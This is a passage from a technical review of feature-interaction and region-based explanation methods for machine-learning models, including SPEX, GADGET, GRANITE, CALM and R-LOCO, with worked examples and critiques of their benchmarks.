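| Reversed | A and B both exceed τ in size and have opposite signs | x1 in 2·x1 − 3·x1·x2 at (0.9, 0.9): A = 0.20, B = −0.28 |
| Amplified | B is larger than A in size | income, AND rule, both conditions hold: A = 0.25, B = 0.5 |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D | income, OR rule, both conditions hold: A = 0.25, B = 0, C = 0.25 |
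| Gated | none of the above | income, AND rule, poor credit record: A = 0.25, B = 0, C = −0.25 |

Because fitted models are noisy, the method resamples the background cases 300 times and reports the most frequent label and how often it occurred. It assigns the label "inactive" or "standalone" if the relevant effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These labels can mislead a reader who doesn't know the rules for assigning them. At (0.5, 0.5) in the product model, A and B are both zero, so both features are labelled "inactive", although changing either one could move the prediction anywhere between 0 and 0.5. In the model x2·sign(x1), x1 completely determines the direction in which x2 acts, but x2 is labelled "amplified" and never "reversed", because it has no average direction to reverse. All three flips in the three-way exclusive-or are also labelled "amplified", and a reader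 can't tell from the label that the effect takes three features and not two.

### How accurate are the labels?

Oh tested whether the method could name the mechanism in functions where the formula makes the right answer clear. Half of the test cases were gated or redundant and the rest were amplified, reversed or standalone. The models were random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to noisy data:

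| Method | Overall accuracy | Gated cases | Redundant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII values read by sign | 0.49–0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Oh's labels | 0.86–0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Oh's rules applied to k-SII values | 0.88–0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| k-SII values plus the sign of the partner's effect | 0.91–0.94 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The zeros in the first row make the improvement look larger than it is. Guessing at random between "gated" and "redundant" would have gotten half of those cases right and raised the overall accuracy to about 0.75.

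The third row shows that the labels don't depend on Oh's four inputs. An analyst can take the feature's main effect as A, add all of its pair values to get B, and use the summed scores of the other features as C. The last row does best, but it requires knowing which feature is the partner.

The same substitution worked less well with SHAP interaction values for tree models. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.81, and the method recognized only 40 percent of the reversed cases.

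Oh's method is slightly worse than k-SII at *finding* interacting pairs. In fitted models, 86 to 91 percent of its top-ranked pairs were true interactions, compared with 94 to 95 percent for k-SII. Both methods made practically no errors when Oh applied them to the true functions instead.

The threshold τ matters more than the choice of model. At the default threshold, labels for fitted models agreed with labels for the true function about 95 percent of the time. With a threshold ten times lower, agreement fell to between 60 and 70 percent because the method began assigning labels to noise.

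On real data, features with similar SHAP values often had different labels. Oh used random forests that predicted insurance charges, wine quality, Californian house prices and bicycle rentals, and compared pairs of SHAP values that had the same sign and differed by at most 10 percent. Oh included only active features whose labels had a confidence of at least 0.8. Across the four datasets, 45 to 57 percent of the pairs had different labels. For two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it was labelled "standalone" in one and "amplified" in the other.

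Oh then tried to predict the labels from SHAP scores. From a feature's SHAP value alone, Oh could tell gated from redundant features 59 percent of the time. Adding the feature's main effect and interactions raised this to 66 percent, and adding the summed SHAP values of all the other features raised it to 96 percent. As with the guarantor and the credit record, the missing information was in the other features' scores.

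The labels describe the model rather than the data. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, boosted trees relied mostly on one of the two, and the method labeled the other "inactive" rather than "redundant" in 72 percent of cases. The method is 1.4 to 15 times slower than a standard SHAP estimate. Nobody has yet tested whether the labels help people predict what a model will do.

### Smoking and body-mass index

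Oh's clearest real example is the random forest for medical insurance charges, which uses data on 1,338 people. The standalone effect of smoking ignores a smoker's other features, so it is about $18,800 for every smoker. The in-context effect is roughly $26,000 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and $10,000 for other smokers. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect, so it changes sign at an index of 30, from −$8,800 to +$7,200.

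The standalone effect falls between the two in-context effects because it averages over the body-mass indexes in the background sample. If the effect has only these two levels, a standalone effect of $18,800 implies that about 55 percent of that sample has an index of 30 or above. With the same model and a sample of thinner people, the standalone effect would be smaller and the positive interaction larger.

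To find which feature smoking interacts with, Oh computed values for pairs of features, holding all others at the case's own values. The interaction between smoking and body-mass index averaged $3,464 in size, and the next largest, between age and number of children, averaged $899. In a separate run on 30 people, all five smokers with an index of at least 30 got the label "amplified".

Oh also found a correlation of 0.96 between the in-context effect of smoking and the change in the prediction when smoking status is flipped. This is weaker support than it seems. For a yes-or-no feature, the in-context effect equals the flipped difference multiplied by the share of background people with the opposite status, so the two must agree closely. The small number of cases is a bigger concern, since the $7,200 figure comes from only seven smokers.

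### Finding interactions in text

Oh's largest dataset had 226 features, but a language model's input can have thousands of words, and the meaning of one word often depends on others. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give positive scores to "never" and "fails", but the praise comes from the two words together.

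To measure such effects, an analyst can replace some of the words with a placeholder and record how the model's output changes. Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible as texts get longer, since a text of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words. Earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

SPEX writes the model's output as

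f(M) = Σ_T (−1)^|M ∩ T|·F(T),

where M is the set of masked words and the sum runs over all sets of words T. Each set adds F(T) to the output if an even number of its words are masked and subtracts F(T) if the number is odd. The size of F(T) is the strength of the interaction.

The method assumes that only a few of the coefficients F(T) are large, and that these belong to small sets of words. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients collect in groups, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Further masks flip the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies the words in its set, much as an error-correcting code identifies the damaged bits in a message. For a text of 100 words and interactions of up to five words, this takes about 20,000 calls to the model.

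Kang and colleagues judged the results by how well they predicted the model's output for new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20 percent better than methods that score single words. In another test, a model had to answer a question from 128 sentences, and the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that this kind of annotation doesn't record how the marked pieces combine. The match therefore confirms which sentences matter, but not the logic that connects them.

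Twenty thousand calls to a large model take a lot of computation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important interactions tend to be nested. When a set of words was among the strongest interactions, on average more than 80 percent of the sets formed by removing one word from it were too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

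Trees do less well when the interactions aren't nested. For example, if masking any one of three words always flips the output, only the set of all three has a large coefficient, and the coefficients of its pairs don't indicate that it matters. The trees may also imitate the language model imperfectly. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, adds an estimate of the difference between the trees and the model. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data. But the correction mainly helps with single features and pairs, and for larger interactions it can add more noise than it removes.

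All of these methods for text depend on strong interactions being rare, which so far seems to be the case. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that most interactions were negligible in models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduced a model's output for every possible mask. Trying every mask is practical only for inputs with few parts, so this result is weaker evidence about long documents.

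Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model judged the statement "You should not pull the lever" to be false 92.1 percent of the time, apparently because it recognized the original dilemma.

SHAP attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX attributed it to an interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* by changing the text. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence that the SHAP explanation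 was incomplete. To show that the mistake depends on all four words, they would also have to replace "pulling" and "lever" without replacing "trolley".

The sign of an interaction is ambiguous in these models, as it was for the loan applicants. When a model described a picture as "a dog playing with a basketball", SPEX found positive interactions between the dog and the ball and negative ones between different parts of the dog. Kang and colleagues interpret the negative values as redundancy, because one part of a dog is often enough to recognize it. This is plausible, but a negative value could also mean that one part of the picture suppresses the effect of another. Ruling this out would require checking that each part of the dog supports the answer by itself, as the guarantor supports the loan.

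## Can the data be divided into regions where one ranking holds?

A long list of interactions is hard to read, and so are thousands of explanations for single cases. Some models can instead be summarized with a separate ranking for each of a few groups. In the hospital example, where a blood test matters only for patients with a rare condition, one ranking covers patients with the condition and another covers everyone else. Several methods look for groups like these. Some require the analyst to name the context beforehand, while others search for it. The methods also differ in what the cases in a group should have in common.

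### Testing a context the analyst already suspects

Sutera and colleagues choose a context variable, such as a patient's sex, and test which features depend on it. The obvious test, comparing importance scores from a random forest trained on all the data with scores from a separate forest for each context value, can miss context-dependent features because opposite changes cancel out. In their four-valued example, learning the context doubles X1's information for one value of X2 and removes it for the other, so every forest gives X1 the same score. Separate forests also split their data in different ways, so part of any difference between their scores comes from the trees rather than the context.

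Their own measure uses a single forest of trees that choose their splits at random, trained on all the data without the context variable. Wherever a tree splits on feature Xm, the measure compares the information Xm supplies with and without the context value xc:

score(Xm) = (1/N)·Σ p(t)·|I(Y; Xm | t) − I(Y; Xm | t, Xc = xc)|

Here N is the number of trees, the sum runs over all nodes t that split on Xm, and p(t) is the share of cases that reach node t. The absolute value keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling. In the four-valued example, half of the trees split on X2 first. X1 then supplies 0.5 bits at each of the two nodes below if the context is unknown. If the context is known, X1 supplies 1 bit at one node and nothing at the other, so the difference is 0.5 bits at both. In the other half of the trees, X1 comes first and the context makes no difference. Averaged over all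 trees, the score is 0.25. Sutera and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and trees, the score is zero for every context value exactly when the feature is context-independent.

Estimates of information from limited data are never exactly zero, so Sutera and colleagues shuffle the context variable 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled version scores as high as the original.

They tried this on 132 patients whose cancer had spread, to predict which of 22 sites the cancer had started in. The context was the patient's sex. Among women, the tumour's tissue type and whether the cancer had reached the neck were much less informative than among all patients. Among men, the same was true of two features that record cancer in the peritoneum and the abdomen. With 16 features and two sexes there were 32 tests, so one or two should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The abdominal result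 (p = 0.028) could be one of them, but for the other three features none of the 1,000 shuffles matched the real score.

A second example, on gene activity in brain tumours, is less convincing. The new measure detected 49 context-dependent links between genes in one tumour subtype and 26 in another, compared with 3 and 4 for the simpler comparison of forests. But the 32 genes form 992 ordered pairs, so at a 5 percent threshold with no correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce about 50 links per subtype.

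### Searching for the boundary

An analyst who doesn't know the context needs an algorithm to find it. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) propose one, GADGET, in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. It divides the data so that the ceteris-paribus profiles within each region are as close to parallel as possible.

GADGET first subtracts from each profile its own average, so that differences in height don't count. Let h_ij(z) be the centred profile of feature j for case i, at the value z. For a region A, the remaining spread is

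R_j(A) = Σ_z Σ_i (h_ij(z) − average of h_ij(z) over A)²,

where the sums run over a grid of values in the region and over all cases in it. For every feature and every possible threshold, GADGET adds up the spread on both sides of the split, over all features of interest, and picks the split with the smallest total. It then repeats the search within each part, as a decision tree does.

In the switch model, half of the centred profiles of x1 equal z, and the other half, where x3 is negative, are flat at 0. Their average is z/2, so every profile is z/2 away from it, and the squared distance averages 1/12. The same holds for x2. Each centred profile of x3 is a step from −(x1 − x2)/2 to +(x1 − x2)/2. These steps average to 0, so their mean squared distance from the average is 1/6.

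| Feature | Spread over the whole population | Spread after splitting at x3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/12 | 0 |
| x2 | 1/12 | 0 |
| x3 | 1/6 | 0 |

After this split, every profile of x1 equals z where x3 is positive and is flat elsewhere. Splitting at x1 = 0 would reduce the total spread by only about 40 percent, so GADGET splits on x3.

Each region now has a ranking that fits all of its cases. If replacement values come only from the same region, x1 has a permutation importance of 2/3 where x3 is positive, and x2 has none. In the other region, only x2 matters. The switch, x3, has no importance in either region because its sign never changes within one. It appears only in the description of the boundary, so a report that shows the rankings without that description would omit a feature that matters as much as x1 by the global score.

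Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a neural network trained on 500 simulated cases, in which the outcome was 3·x1 if x3 was positive and −3·x1 otherwise, plus x3 and noise. The partial dependence curve for x1 was almost flat. A single split at x3 = −0.003 removed 98.6 percent of the spread in the profiles of x1, and 99 percent over all features. They prove that the spread can always reach zero if GADGET can split on every feature involved in the interactions, although this can take many splits.

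Marginal replacement can create unrealistic combinations of values when features are correlated. When Herbinger and colleagues made x1 nearly equal to x3, the profiles included combinations that were absent from the network's training data. A version of GADGET that uses local slopes, measured only at values of x1 close to each case's own, avoided this problem and still found approximately the right split.

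Models also learn chance interactions in the training data. To screen these out, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes to break their link to the features, retrain the model and measure how much the profiles spread. They repeat this to estimate how much spread noise alone produces. GADGET can then focus on features whose profiles spread more than that.

### Regions where the methods agree

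GADGET works with the shapes of effects. GRANITE, the 2026 method Herbinger and colleagues used for the bicycle rankings by working day, can also work with importance scores. It searches for regions where two explanation methods give the same result. If both methods handle correlated features the same way, they can differ only because of interactions. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this difference is a weighted sum of interaction terms, so removing it also removes the interactions.

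For single cases, GRANITE can compare the standalone effect, which leaves interactions out, with the in-context effect, which includes them in full. It adds up the squared differences over features and cases and looks for the split that reduces this sum most. In the switch model, the standalone effect of x1 is x1/2, and its in-context effect is either x1 or 0. The squared difference averages 1/12, the same as the spread that GADGET measures. For independent features, the average squared difference also equals the gap between a feature's total and first-order indices, multiplied by the variance of the predictions.

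GRANITE can instead compare marginal with conditional replacement, whose results differ because features are correlated. In the earlier model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 and x3 are each −1 or 1, splitting on x2 removes the interaction and splitting on x3 removes the dependence between x3 and x4. An analyst who wants every method to agree needs both splits, which create four regions.

On the hourly bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues learned the regions from training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. These are the results for boosted trees, as a percentage of the disagreement without any regions:

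| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone and in-context effects | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Permutation importance and a version without interactions | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Average curves, marginal and conditional | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Permutation importance, marginal and conditional | 26 | 6 | 3 |

Results for neural networks and random forests were similar. A few regions can evidently capture most of the interactions in this dataset, but the regions depend on the goal. GRANITE split mainly on working day and hour to reduce interactions, but it split on hour and temperature to bring marginal and conditional curves together.

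Methods can also agree on a score that doesn't answer the reader's question. In both regions of the switch model, every method gives x3 zero importance, which would mislead someone deciding whether to measure x3.

### Building the regions into the model

GADGET and GRANITE explain a model that already exists. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses regions to build a new model that needs no separate explanation. It calls this a conditionally additive local model, or CALM. The prediction is a constant plus one curve per feature, as in an additive model, but a feature can have several curves, and the values of the other features determine which one applies:

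f(x) = c + Σ_j g_j,r(x_j), where the region r depends on all features except x_j.

For classification, the sum gives the log-odds. In a model of the bicycle data, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

To fit a CALM, the software first trains an accurate black-box model. It then grows a small decision tree for each feature that has substantial interactions, using GADGET's measure of spread, and keeps only the trees that help reproduce the black box. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data. Using a separate tree for each feature keeps the result compact. In the bicycle model, humidity didn't interact with any other feature, so it kept a single curve. A partition shared by all features would have split that curve by working day only because the effect of the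 hour depends on it.

On 24 real datasets, CALM was never clearly less accurate than an ordinary additive model. Where boosted trees did better than the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37 percent of the gap for numerical outcomes and 31 percent for classification. Additive models with extra terms for pairs of features were more accurate than CALM on 8 of the 14 numerical datasets and 3 of the 10 classification datasets, but they used about 15 two-dimensional surfaces on average, while CALM added about eight curves.

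The curves are easy to read but don't always show the full effect of changing a feature. The bicycle model switches to different curves for temperature and year between 6 and 7 a.m. Moving a case across that boundary changes its prediction by the difference on the hour curve plus a jump of 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the other features. CALM marks such points with a dotted line.

Refitting the model on different parts of the data gave the same tree structure in all five fits for 71 percent of the 376 features. This figure somewhat overstates the stability because it includes features that had no splits in any fit. Most features had no splits, since the models contained fewer than seven conditional interactions per dataset.

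The paper also reports a test of whether people can read the curves. Twenty-five participants answered questions about how predicted rentals would change with the hour. They got 54 percent right using CALM's curves and 34 percent right using the curves and heatmaps of a model with pair terms. The study didn't balance the order of the two displays, so practice may account for part of this difference.

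### Grouping cases by their importance scores

Decision trees define regions by thresholds on the features. R-LOCO, a three-step method that Amoukou and Brunel propose as a remedy for leakage, instead groups cases that have similar importance scores.

The first step is to compute LOCO for every case separately, as the increase in squared error when the model is retrained without feature j:

Δ_j = (y − f_−j(x))² − (y − f(x))²

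where y is the true outcome, f the full model and f_−j the model without feature j. Amoukou and Brunel also divide by the variance of the outcome, which doesn't affect the ranking. A clustering algorithm then groups cases whose lists of scores are similar. Their default, affinity propagation, determines the number of clusters itself. In the last step, R-LOCO averages the scores within each cluster, and every member receives these averages as its explanation.

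Here are the scores for the switch model, assuming that all the models predict perfectly given their features:

| Case (x1, x2, x3) | Δ1 | Δ2 | Δ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.49 |
| (0.8, −0.6, −0.5) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Average where x3 is positive | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average where x3 is negative | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If the clusters match the two branches, the feature that is inactive in a branch scores exactly zero there. The switch still scores 1/6, unlike in GADGET's regions, because R-LOCO trains its models on the whole population. Amoukou and Brunel prove for piecewise linear models that a cluster's scores don't depend on the formulas for other regions, as long as the cluster lies within one true region. If some of its members come from other regions, the error is proportional to their share of the cluster.

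The analyst can't compute Δ_j for a new case without the true outcome, so R-LOCO assigns the case to a cluster by its distance from the members' feature values. This distance includes all features, even irrelevant ones. In the switch model, (0.8, −0.6, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.6, −0.1) are very close together but fall in different branches. The published rule also sums the distances instead of averaging them, which favours small clusters.

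### How well does R-LOCO find the active features?

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three formulas with independent features, over 50 runs. The piecewise linear one is x1 + x2 if x6 is negative and x3 + x4 if it is positive, with x5 unused. The curved one has a similar switch between two sums that include squares and square roots. The third has two switches, each of which selects one of two products, so features also interact within the regions. If k features are active in a case, the test counts how many of them are among the k highest scores. The table shows the percentage found:

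| Method | Piecewise linear | Curved | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO with clusters of feature values | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| Global LOCO | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |

Most of R-LOCO's errors come from clustering, since it makes few mistakes when given the true regions. Extra clusters did little harm as long as they were large enough. With k-means, another clustering algorithm, the result for the piecewise linear formula stayed between 96 and 98 percent with 2 to 20 clusters. With interactions, there are four true regions, and the result was lowest, at 57 percent, with only two clusters.

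A decision tree can also turn the clusters into readable rules. Amoukou and Brunel trained one to predict cluster membership in the piecewise linear example, and its first split was at x6 = 0, the true boundary. When they clustered the feature values instead, the tree's first split was on x5, which the formula does not include.

The test suits R-LOCO in several ways. It leaves out the switching features, so it doesn't show whether a method can identify what determines the context. It also defines the correct answer as the features with nonzero coefficients in the case's region. All leakage therefore counts as an error, though whether it should is disputed for SHAP. In the formula with products, a feature counts as active even when changing it would have no effect because the feature it is multiplied by is zero.

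SHAP's result of 41 percent for the piecewise linear formula is also suspiciously low, since picking two of the five candidates at random would find 40 percent of the active features. Exact SHAP values there, as in the switch model, are three quarters of the feature's own value for active features and a quarter for inactive ones, so the two highest scores should include about 80 percent of the active features. Leakage alone can't explain such a low result, so the benchmark probably exaggerates R-LOCO's advantage over SHAP.

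The benchmark also lacks a comparison with scores for single cases. With perfect models, Δ_j is zero for every inactive feature even before clustering, and so are the CLIQUE scores of Bladen and colleagues. Clustering might still help by averaging out the noise of imperfect models, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

Nobody knows the active features in real data, so Amoukou and Brunel set each case's highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much a boosted-tree model's error grew. On a diabetes dataset, R-LOCO's rankings did better than all the others. On Californian house prices, R-LOCO was best at picking the top three features, while FD-Trees, an earlier method that looks for regions where explanations agree, was slightly better beyond that. R-LOCO was also better at identifying features whose removal did little harm. Clustering SHAP values instead of changes in error gave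 no improvement over ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data.

This test measures changes in error, as R-LOCO's scores do, so it gives R-LOCO an advantage over methods that explain predictions. Zero can also be an unrealistic replacement value. For example, if the features haven't been rescaled, setting latitude to zero would place a Californian district on the equator.

### When two regions have the same scores

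Amoukou and Brunel describe a model on which R-LOCO's clustering fails. The model predicts x2 times the sign of x1. If both features average to zero, the best prediction with either one removed is 0, and the squared error rises by x2². Every case therefore has the scores (x2², x2²), whatever the sign of x1, so the clusters can't separate cases where raising x2 raises the prediction from cases where it lowers it.

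This does not harm a ranking, because the two features tie in both regions, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether to increase or decrease x2.

To fix this, Amoukou and Brunel add the signed change in the prediction, f − f_−j, to each case's list of scores. The signed change is x2 if x1 is positive and −x2 if it is negative, which they say makes the two regions easy to distinguish. But this works only if x2 always has the same sign, and in their example x2 averages zero, so it must take both signs. A case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.5 and another with x1 = −1 and x2 = 0.5 have identical extended lists, with squared changes of 0.25 and signed changes of −0.5, even though x2 acts in opposite directions. The signed changes separate cases by the sign of the prediction rather than by region.

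GADGET works well on this model because it compares whole profiles. A single split at x1 = 0 separates the rising profiles of x2 from the falling ones.

Methods that build trees one split at a time can also miss interactions that only show up after two splits. In the exclusive-or of three coin flips, the direction of x1's effect depends on x2 and x3 together. If a tree for x1 splits on x2, half of the profiles on each side still rise and half still fall. CALM accepts a split only if it reduces the spread by more than 5 percent, so it would reject this split and never go on to split on x3.

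### Interactions without a boundary

Unlike the earlier examples, the product model has no sharp boundaries, because the slope for x1 is x2, which changes gradually. Dividing x2 into k equal bands reduces the spread in the profiles of x1 to 1/k² of its original size. Two bands leave a quarter of the spread, and ten leave 1 percent.

A reader who only wants the right ranking has a similar problem. By slope, x1 ranks first whenever x2 is larger than x1, so the boundary is the diagonal line x1 = x2. GADGET, GRANITE and CALM split on one feature at a time and can only approximate a diagonal by a staircase. Suppose we cut the square of possible cases into quarters, then keep quartering only those pieces that still contain both rankings:

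| Regions | Share of cases in a region with a single ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 22 | 87.5% |
| 46 | about 94% |

Each further step roughly doubles the number of regions and halves the share of cases that remain mixed. With 46 regions, the two slopes in a mixed region differ by at most 1/16, so a wrong order there hardly matters. But the rule "the feature with the lower value matters more" gives the same information and is easier to read than 46 rankings.

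Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly and that smooth changes may require many regions. They address this by leaving interactions between pairs of features in place and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more. The product model then needs no splits, because one surface shows the pair's joint effect completely. They demonstrate this approach on a model equal to x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 if x3 is positive and −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 otherwise. One split on x3 removes the interactions among three features, leaving a main effect and a product on each side.

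Dividing the data into a few ranges sometimes approximates a smooth interaction well enough for prediction. CALM's test on simulated data included the interaction log|x2|·sin(πx3/2). An additive model explained 53 percent of the variance in the outcome, CALM explained 96 percent with four ranges of x3, and a model with a pair term explained 97 percent. This accuracy doesn't guarantee the right ranking for every case, because each curve is still an average over its range.

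Importance can also be computed without fixed regions. In *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026) look for a neighbourhood around the case of interest in which the model or the data behave stably. Within it, they compute importance over all models that predict nearly as well as the best one, so the result doesn't depend on which of several equally good models the analyst trained. They report that this detects local patterns that global methods miss. But each case can have its own neighbourhood, so the method doesn't produce a short list of regions.

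With fixed regions, the analyst has to decide when to stop splitting. With at most one split between a feature and its curve, CALM closed a median of 17 percent of the accuracy gap to boosted trees on the numerical datasets. Two levels of splits closed 37 percent and three closed 49 percent, but each level roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow. Herbinger and colleagues recommend deep trees to GADGET users who want uniform regions and shallow trees to those who want few regions. The amount of data also limits splitting. In a test set of 1,000 patients, only about 100 have the hospital's rare condition, and dividing them into five age bands would leave about 20 patients for each ranking.
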